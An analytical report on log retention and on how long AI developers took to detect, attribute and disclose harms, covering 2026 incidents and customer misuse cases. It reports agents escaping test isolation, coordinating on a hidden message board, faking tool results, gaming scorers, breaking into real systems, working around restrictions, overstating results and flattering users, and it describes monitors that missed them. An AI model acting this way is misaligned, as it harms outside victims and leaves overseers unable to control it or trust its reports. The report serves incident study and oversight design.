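The best argument for keeping logs longer is that victims cannot control when they discover a harm. Suppose the delay between an event and a request for its log follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so that many delays are short and a few are very long. A developer that keeps logs for 30 days would still have the requested log in 39% of cases, and one that keeps them for six months would have it in 95%. Keeping logs for two years would add only about five more percentage points and would quadruple the stored data. Nobody knows the real distribution, but if typical delays are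 around two months, moving from 30 days to six months brings most of the benefit.

The case for deleting logs early is also strong, because almost everything in them concerns people who harmed nobody. At 100 million conversations a day, six months of logs would hold about 18 billion conversations. If one in a million were harmful, the developer would be storing all of them to keep 18,000 harmful ones. Agent logs can be especially sensitive, since they may contain passwords, medical files and whole inboxes. Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names offers limited protection, because attackers can sometimes recover the hidden information. Once the developer deletes a log, nobody can steal it or obtain it through a court order.

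Developers also have a self-interested reason to delete logs early. Hoefer observes that a candid incident report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when, and a detailed log can do the same. GovAI proposes trying safe harbour arrangements that would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. These could weaken the incentive to delete logs, but they might also make it harder for victims to get compensation.

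Ezell and colleagues favour a default period that a developer can extend for an investigation, with longer storage where harm is more likely or could be worse, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. A developer could also delete the text after 30 days but keep the time, account, model version and request identifier for six months or longer. These details still carry some privacy risk because they show when and how often a customer used the model. But the clinic's software company could have used them to identify which developer's model issued the delete command, even if the company's own log held the only remaining copy of the text.

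## Incidents caused by developers' own agents in 2026

The 2026 incidents with the best-documented dates happened in tests and internal work, not in customers' use. OpenAI, Anthropic or a testing partner chose the tasks, started the agents and kept the transcripts. These transcripts record each agent's reasoning and actions and identify the model, and the developer could usually search them without asking a deployer. These conditions favour detection, so delays in customer use could easily be longer. But developers often switch off their usual safeguards to measure how well a model can attack computers, so a released product might have blocked some of the actions described below.

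### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can build a working attack on a known software flaw. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They could reach one shared service, a software store called Artifactory, and they misused it to leave each other messages and to get onto the internet. Agents in earlier training runs had already done the same. The technical report by OpenAI gives these dates:

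- **26 May:** Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the improvised message board and getting internet access it should not have.
- **27 June:** A security tool reports agents scanning the research network. Responders trace the scan to ExploitGym and find the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
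- **5 July:** Artifactory has crashed under the agents' traffic, and a new alert leads responders to an unauthorised user and signs of an administrator-level break-in. They take the service offline and rebuild it.
- **7–8 July:** Evaluations resume, and within about a day agents are back on the internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly announces the attack.
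- **19 July:** An alert at 12:03 UTC reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asks Hugging Face to revoke them, and learns that the two companies are investigating the same incident.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its role.

The attribution on 20 July depended on evidence from both companies. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI reported. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside storage account that the agents had used. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. OpenAI therefore knew by then that Hugging Face had suffered harm, but did not know that its own agents were responsible.

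OpenAI was also somewhat lucky. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the server address to OpenAI, but nobody knows how long that would have taken.

Counting from 11 July slightly understates OpenAI's eight-day detection delay, because its agents had misused outside systems before then. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's leaked access code to look for a file, and on 9 July agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

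### Why the earlier alerts did not lead to recognition

Staff at OpenAI had seen the message board twice before the breach, once in late May and again on 27 June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. One team had seen the agents' behaviour in May and another handled security alerts in July, and OpenAI had no clear rule for when one had to tell the other.

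Each alert also had an innocent explanation. Agents taking a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so an alert about network scanning was probably caused by the test itself. This is another form of the base-rate problem. The responders on 27 June correctly identified the source of the scan, which probably made it seem less urgent.

On 5 July they had much stronger evidence, but they appear to have treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. They blocked the known routes, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. These steps were sensible but did not address the agents' tendency to look for another route. Rebuilding the service also cleared the message board, although OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage.

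Nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning, which was the most informative evidence. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors for many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but had not run them on these evaluations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) shows what such a monitor could have read, and that the signs were neither rare nor subtle. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the review with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The review did not cover OpenAI's response or safeguards, so it cannot explain why staff made the decisions they did.

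About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. Many wrote openly that they were cheating or that the attack was outside their task. The agents tried to deceive the test's automated scorer, but METR found no sign in their reasoning that they wanted to deceive people. The statistical difficulty of detecting a faint signal therefore explains little of this delay. A monitor that read even a small sample of the agents' reasoning would probably have found something alarming on the first evening.

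Understanding the whole incident was much harder. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these AI analysts missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure. Another reported that an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the analysts had misled it on purpose.

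The records were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found tool results that an agent had faked, so the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. The cases it found were small, obvious tests. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. Tamper-resistant logs would not prevent this, because the entries were already false when they were logged.

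OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have". The alert on 27 June came 14 days before the breach, and the observation in May more than six weeks before.

### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

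In each case, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden text. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

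The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had been in Anthropic's records for three months or more. Finding the incidents took one day. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a spot check of 1,000 random runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them.

PyPI's automated security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal did not alert Anthropic to its own model's involvement. The company learned what had happened only when it read the transcript.

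The July search also missed some transcripts because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and the agent overlooked some that had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR to review. A scan of the missing transcripts revealed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. That incident went undetected for at least six months, and Anthropic might have taken longer to find it without METR's review to prepare for.

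Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It worked in two stages:

1. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million. At five minutes each, human readers would have needed almost 400 working years.

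The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the scan. A method that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the scan, so an incident of a different kind might be harder to find. The result doesn't show how many milder incidents there were.

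Anthropic's speed in July made its first account less accurate. That account described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The affected organisations had compromised systems to repair, so they were still better off with a notice on 27 July than with a correct explanation weeks later.

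### The police tip, the government forms and the UK test

The false tip to the Philadelphia police arose from a more ordinary task. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. On 18 July it reached a police website about unsolved murders and filled in the form, indicating it might have information about one of the murders.

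Anthropic discovered in late September that its AI had submitted a false homicide tip to a website. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) puts the delay at more than two months. Philadelphia police said they knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

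In a report published on 9 October, Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in that report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic said it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

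In both cases Claude submitted a form meant for the public, so it did not have to break into anything. An agent's submission also looks much like one from a member of the public. A monitor designed to detect hacking would probably miss both cases. To detect the problem, it would need information showing that the task did not permit a real submission.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident in its own cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the tests. Internet access alone had been a warning sign in Anthropic's search, but it could not be one here because the institute had deliberately given the model access. Of these incidents, this one is the closest to customer use, because an outside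 organisation ran the model and reported what it did.

### How long each step took

All dates in the table are from 2026. "Notice" means telling the people or organisations affected.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Attribution | Notice | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | Earliest in April | 24 July | 24 July | From 27 July | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
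| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August at the earliest | With detection | After detection | At least 6 months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | With detection | 7 October | 81 days |
| Forms sent to a government website | Before 9 October | Before 9 October | With detection | By 9 October | – |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Before 4 August | By 4 August, by the institute | With detection | Public report on 4 August | – |

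Where the dates are known, detecting the harm took most of the time. Attribution added almost nothing to Anthropic's delays because the company found the harm by reading the transcript of the model that caused it. In the Hugging Face incident, the harm became public first, and OpenAI then had to connect it to its own agents. A developer whose customer's agent causes harm will more often be in OpenAI's position than Anthropic's, and will usually have less evidence.

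In the cases with known dates, notice came between less than a day and about two weeks after detection. These dates don't show whether the law required notice. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach.

### What prompted the discoveries

None of the discoveries whose trigger is known began with a monitor recognising the harm as it happened. OpenAI's investigation began with an alert about a different attack by its agents. Anthropic began its July search because OpenAI had disclosed its incident, and Anthropic's fourth incident emerged because METR was about to examine the records. Anthropic's delays therefore mostly measure how long the company went without a reason to look.

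This suggests that developers could detect such incidents sooner with fairly little effort by running the July search every week. They would find an incident of the same kind within about eight days, counting a day for the search, but only if the search covered the right transcripts, which the July search did not.

Victims' complaints would have been a poor way to detect these incidents. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. The Philadelphia police had not noticed anything either, because the spam filter kept the false tip from detectives and nobody at the department had a reason to ask where it came from. A harmless outcome can therefore delay detection of behaviour that might do real damage on a website with a weaker filter.

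### What a few disclosed cases cannot show

The table includes only incidents that have been found, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose two incidents happen on the first day of every month in 2026, one of which takes a month to discover and the other a year. By the end of December, the developer would know of 11 incidents, all discovered after one month, although the average delay for all the year's incidents would be six and a half months.

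The number of incidents a company discloses also depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic has more rows in the table than OpenAI, but it also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for this kind of behaviour and published what it found. OpenAI reviewed millions of its own runs, mainly to understand how the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had developed. A company that discloses no incidents may have safe agents, or it may not have searched. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta also admitted in the weeks after the breach that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

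The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. This shows that the incidents in the table are not isolated, but estimating a rate would require knowing how many runs each company had and what share of them it had examined.

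These delays also do not apply directly to customers' use. Anthropic could find the January incident in August because it still had the transcript. Under the default of keeping business customers' records for 30 days, the records of that incident, the earliest April incident and the July police tip would have expired before Anthropic looked, and those cases would have had no detection date. But agents may also cause this kind of harm less often in ordinary use. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its break-ins unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and its released models have additional safeguards. That argument applies less well to the police tip, because the task there had nothing to do with hacking.

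### The changes to monitoring

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something concerning, and severe alerts page responders at any hour. It is also adding sensors to its servers, setting tripwires that agents might trigger, and building a way to stop all runs of a given evaluation at once.

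On 19 July, OpenAI staff took five and a half hours from the first alert to begin stopping the runs. During that time, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems. If the first alert had counted as severe and paged someone immediately, OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing severe alerts would have triggered a pause about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

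It is less clear that the rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June. The responders attributed that alert to a hacking test, and the rule's effect would depend largely on whether such an explanation makes an alert a false positive. OpenAI is writing more specific triggers, including one for unauthorised coordination between agents, which would apply to the message board whatever the agents' task was. It is also specifying which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

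Before August, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. That month, it introduced a classifier that watches for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A modified version now runs in higher-risk training environments, and Anthropic reviews most other internal use of its most advanced agents after the fact.

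Anthropic tested several of these monitors on the incidents it had found:

- The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.
- The cyber classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents.
- The classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three.
- New monitors that read an agent's reasoning afterwards caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because Claude's repeated claim that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too.

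That last failure shows a serious weakness in chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's agents mostly wrote plainly that they were cheating, so a monitor could rely on their stated reasoning. With Mythos 5, a monitor would have needed to give more weight to the model's actions, such as publishing a package in a public library, than to its explanations for them.

Outsiders have limited ways to check these results. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nobody outside the company can evaluate its claim about production safeguards while it withholds the logs. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript but held back others to protect the affected organisations. It has also given METR access to the transcripts and to Anthropic staff for an independent investigation, which could test the claim without making those organisations' data public.

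Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed a monitor's correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so models continued to train in them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI are also trying to remove one cause of the behaviour, tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly. At OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

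Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable, check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and state in the instructions what the agent may and may not do. It also asks them to monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, using a monitor that has been given those limits. Including the limits would help with cases like the police tip, where the action was wrong only because the task didn't allow it. The practices apply to organisations that test models with reduced cyber safeguards, not to customers who use safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5.

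## Misuse by customers: what company reports show

Misuse of released models is harder to date than incidents in a developer's own tests. Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which developers describe selected cases and how they responded. These reports often omit the date the misuse began, so readers cannot calculate how long detection took.

### Two campaigns from 2025

The best-known case is a spying campaign by a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as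 appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its account in November.

Anthropic does not say when the campaign began. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, dates it to September 2025, which would make the detection delay two weeks at most. But MITRE may have taken the month from Anthropic's account, in which case its date is not evidence of when the campaign began.

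The group had told Claude it was doing defensive security testing, and split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. In its examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to copy and sort the contents of a database. A response that takes days can protect organisations the attackers have not yet reached, but it will usually come too late for the first victims.

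The transcripts were also an unreliable record of the damage. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Investigators had to check which break-ins were real, and this probably took up part of the ten days.

The other well-known case from 2025 involved a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms of $75,000 or more. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, Anthropic said the attacks had potentially affected at least 17 organisations "in just the last month". Anthropic said in its November report that it had discovered the case in June, so the month was probably earlier than The Japan Times (2025) assumed when it took the phrase to mean the month before publication. Anthropic does not give the first day of misuse or the date of the ban.

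Anthropic seems to have found the extortion case through what it calls "ad hoc threat hunting", in which staff look for suspicious activity without waiting for an alarm. It started building a classifier for this kind of attack only afterwards.

### The dates that developers publish

Reports from 2026 contain a few more dates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) in February and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) in July. In the table, "withheld" means the developer has not published the date.

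| Case | Start of misuse | First detection | Suspension | Notice to victims | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign (Anthropic) | Withheld | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | Over the next ten days | November 2025 |
| Data extortion (Anthropic) | Withheld | June 2025 | Withheld | Not mentioned | August 2025 |
| North Korean malware group (Anthropic) | Accounts opened 22 October 2024, never used | Immediate | Immediate for two of four accounts | No victims | August 2025 |
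| Smear campaign against a Japanese politician (OpenAI) | Mid-October 2025 | Withheld | Withheld, but no earlier than late October 2025 | Not mentioned | February 2026 |
| Hacktivist using stolen keys (Anthropic) | Spring 2026 | Withheld | Withheld | Not mentioned | September 2026 |
| Software for attack drones (Anthropic) | Mid-May 2026 | Withheld | Withheld, but by August 2026 | Not mentioned | September 2026 |
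| Covert access for virus researchers (Anthropic) | Withheld | May 2026 | May 2026 | No known victims | September 2026 |
| Cambodian scam network (OpenAI) | Withheld | Withheld | Earlier in 2026 | Not mentioned | July 2026 |

Only the North Korean case has a complete set of dates, and the delay was practically zero. The group used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported, so Anthropic's automated system banned two accounts before they sent any requests. The group then abandoned the other two.

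In some other cases, the dates put limits on how long the customers could have operated before Anthropic stopped them. The drone developers began their project in mid-May 2026 and Anthropic had stopped them by the end of August, so they had at most three and a half months. A French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites probably had longer. Anthropic mentions signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes. Anthropic's report covers only operations that it stopped in December or later, so the agency apparently kept its access for at least 11 weeks after that. It is unclear whether Anthropic noticed the articles that day or found them later. Anthropic calls its action an early disruption because few real readers had seen the sites, which had published at least 8,913 articles.

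In the longest case with a stated duration, a Chinese group used Claude at nearly every stage of a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic found this case by ad hoc threat hunting too.

A model can also refuse a request without its developer acting on the account. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The refusal had not stopped the campaign or led to a ban in the roughly two weeks between the requests. OpenAI does not say when its staff first noticed the user.

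### Who noticed first

Anthropic says how it found each of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. Staff investigations uncovered five, internal detection systems found two, and outside tips led to the other two. The research project All Eyes on Wagner reported a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI shared information about repeat offenders on its platform, which led Anthropic to an operator in Kenya. Some of the staff investigations may have started with an automatic alarm, so these figures may understate how much the detection systems contributed.

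Other companies sometimes see a part of the crime that the developer cannot. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead on the Cambodian scam network, whose members wrote messages with ChatGPT and sent them through WhatsApp and other services. Public reporting and information from security partners led Anthropic to many accounts belonging to North Korean IT workers, who were using false identities to get jobs at foreign companies. By then, about 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with jobs they already held.

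Anthropic found a Russian-speaking malware developer through its analysis tool Clio. Within two hours of Claude writing the code, samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files. They came from three countries, which suggests that the malware was already in use. A daily review of accounts would have been too slow to prevent that.

No developer credits a victim or the police with the first lead in any of these cases. The FBI and an impersonated law firm warned the public about one scam that used ChatGPT, but OpenAI does not say whether their warnings led it to the accounts. In July 2026, Microsoft described how a Russian espionage group attacked hotel guests through their Wi-Fi. Anthropic reported the group's use of Claude in September but did not say which company had noticed first.

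### What happens after a ban

A developer that finds one account in a larger operation can ban it at once or wait until it has found the others. Banning at once limits the harm but warns the operator. In the espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. In May 2026 it investigated first, after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. It banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform when the investigation ended that month. Waiting probably did little harm, because the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request.

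The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities, while its customers still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention contracts. The suspension on the date in the table therefore only interrupted the misuse.

Stolen API keys make it harder to attribute misuse to the right person. One group of extortionists used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacktivist in the table, who targeted European political parties, used only stolen keys for a month and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners.

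An outside investigator can also misidentify the model that caused the harm. Anthropic found that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. A harmful answer that appeared to come from Moonshot's Kimi could therefore have come from Claude, and neither the user nor the victim would have known.

A ban may also come too late to stop the misuse. A consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Banning the account stopped further design work, but Anthropic could not switch off the system because it ran on locally installed models.

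The reports contain much less about warning victims than about banning accounts. Another scam operation used ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed each victim and the amount the scammers hoped to extract. OpenAI therefore held information that might have identified people who were still losing money, but does not say whether anyone warned them.

### Tumbler Ridge: a warning before the harm

OpenAI noticed and banned the attacker's account about eight months before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. It decided not to tell the police, so this was not a case of slow detection.

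O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account that month, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critique by the law firm Edelson based on press reports, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. It quotes the standard for referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

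The attacker killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. When the police named the attacker, the company found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and told the police about it too.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had changed its standard. O'Leary says the company had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago". The new criteria recognise that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI would have referred the June account under these criteria. It also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, improve how it detects banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds in its automated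 systems.

If OpenAI loosened the criteria before February, it could have applied the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned, and might then have referred this one in time. O'Leary does not mention OpenAI re-examining those accounts.

One argument for earlier referral is that the police may know about earlier threats or access to weapons, while the developer sees only conversations. Adding a worrying conversation to what the police know could reveal a danger that neither would recognize alone. A ban also stops the developer from monitoring that account without making the person less dangerous. And few people planning violence are likely to tell a chatbot the date, so a standard that requires signs of imminent violence will miss many of them.

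The main argument against wide referral is that nearly everyone reported would be harmless. Suppose reviewers see 50,000 accounts with violent content in a year, five of which belong to people who will carry out an attack. Under a strict standard, they might refer 500 accounts, including one of the five. Referring all 50,000 would add the other four, but also 49,496 harmless people, or more than 12,000 for each additional attacker. If each referral took police ten hours, handling all 50,000 would occupy nearly 300 officers for a year.

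Those harmless people would include novelists, angry teenagers and people seeking help with frightening thoughts. A police visit could harm some of them, and the possibility of one could stop others from asking for help. O'Leary also stresses the privacy of the great majority who use ChatGPT responsibly.

The old standard was probably too strict, as OpenAI's own revision suggests, but we can't tell from the shooting how far to loosen it. We know about the June account because its owner later killed people, but we don't know about similar accounts whose owners did nothing. Setting a sensible threshold would require figures on how many accounts OpenAI reviewed for violence, how many it referred to the police and what they found. O'Leary promises transparency about referrals but gives no such figures.

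### Why the published cases cannot give an average

The cases in the threat reports, like the incidents from developers' own tests, are only those that somebody caught, so they make detection look faster than it is.

The choice of what to publish may have the opposite effect. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. It separately analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, far more than it has described individually. Many of the accounts it hasn't described may have been clumsy and quick to catch. OpenAI (2025) reported just over 40 networks in the 20 months to October 2025. The published delays could therefore be longer than is typical for misuse that developers catch, yet shorter than the average for all misuse.

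Developers could correct part of this by publishing delays for every account they ban, including in routine cases. Exact dates might tell offenders what gave them away, but a count of how many accounts lasted a day, a week or a month before being banned would reveal little. Developers would also need to give the source of the first lead in each case. Some start dates would still be missing, because developers may already have deleted the earliest records.

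Developers could use planted tests to estimate detection times that account for the misuse they miss. Testers would open ordinary accounts and imitate known kinds of misuse against fake targets, without the monitoring staff knowing. Suppose they ran 20 such operations for 90 days and the developer caught 12, six of them by day 12 and the tenth on day 45. The developer took 45 days to catch half of the operations and had not caught the other eight by day 90. If it looked only at the 12 it caught, it would wrongly conclude that it usually needs about 12 days. The results of such tests would depend on how well the testers imitated real offenders, who may be more patient.

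Developers can also use outside tips to estimate how many operations go undetected, provided that they record tips about cases they already know. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 60 operations in a year and outsiders report 20, including 12 that monitoring had already found. Monitoring then caught 60% of the operations that outsiders reported. If it caught the same share of all operations, there were about 100, of which 32 went undetected. The true number would probably be higher, because large and careless operations are easier for both monitoring and outsiders to notice.

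Developers could also search a defined group of accounts, whether or not they had been flagged. Anthropic did something similar when it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had potential for harm. If Anthropic repeated the search on randomly chosen accounts and published how long each case of misuse had lasted, it would have a first estimate of what its monitors miss.

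## Harm to users that shows only in aggregate data

Examining more accounts would help a developer find misuse it has missed, but it would not reveal gradual harm, such as worsening depression, that isn't visible in any single conversation. Harm from bad medical advice or biased decisions can be just as hard to recognise in individual cases, because the person affected might have done no better without the model.

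### Harm above the background rate

Two lawsuits over medical advice show why one user's chat log is not enough to establish that a model caused harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame ChatGPT for designing a schedule to taper off the medication that kept her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The logs can show what ChatGPT advised, but not what either patient would have done without it, since some people stop taking their medication without asking anyone and many wait too long to see a doctor.

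To detect harm across a whole population, the developer has to find an excess over the background rate, which is how often the harm would occur without the model. Suppose 900 million people use a chatbot and 10 in 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it, which is close to the world average. That would be 90,000 deaths a year. If the chatbot raised the rate by 1%, there would be 900 more.

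Chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 300, the square root of 90,000. The developer could therefore detect an excess of 900 if it knew the background rate exactly, but it doesn't. National suicide rates often change by a few per cent from one year to the next, and a chatbot's users differ from the general population in age, country and health. Having more users would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the background rate and not from the count. The chatbot may also prevent some deaths, which would hide some of those it contributes to.

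Biased decisions are easier to test for than the effects of using a chatbot for a year, because the developer can run the model again but can't repeat a year of someone's life with a different chatbot. If a lender's assistant rejects one applicant, the log may not show whether the applicant's ethnicity mattered. But the lender can submit thousands of applications twice, changing only the names. If the model rejects 12% of them under one set of names and 10% under the other, the names account for the difference of two percentage points.

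### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI recognised one problem that affected users broadly in only three days. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

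OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. It watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests run before real users see a model. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. However, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for a release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released the model, a decision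 it later called "the wrong call".

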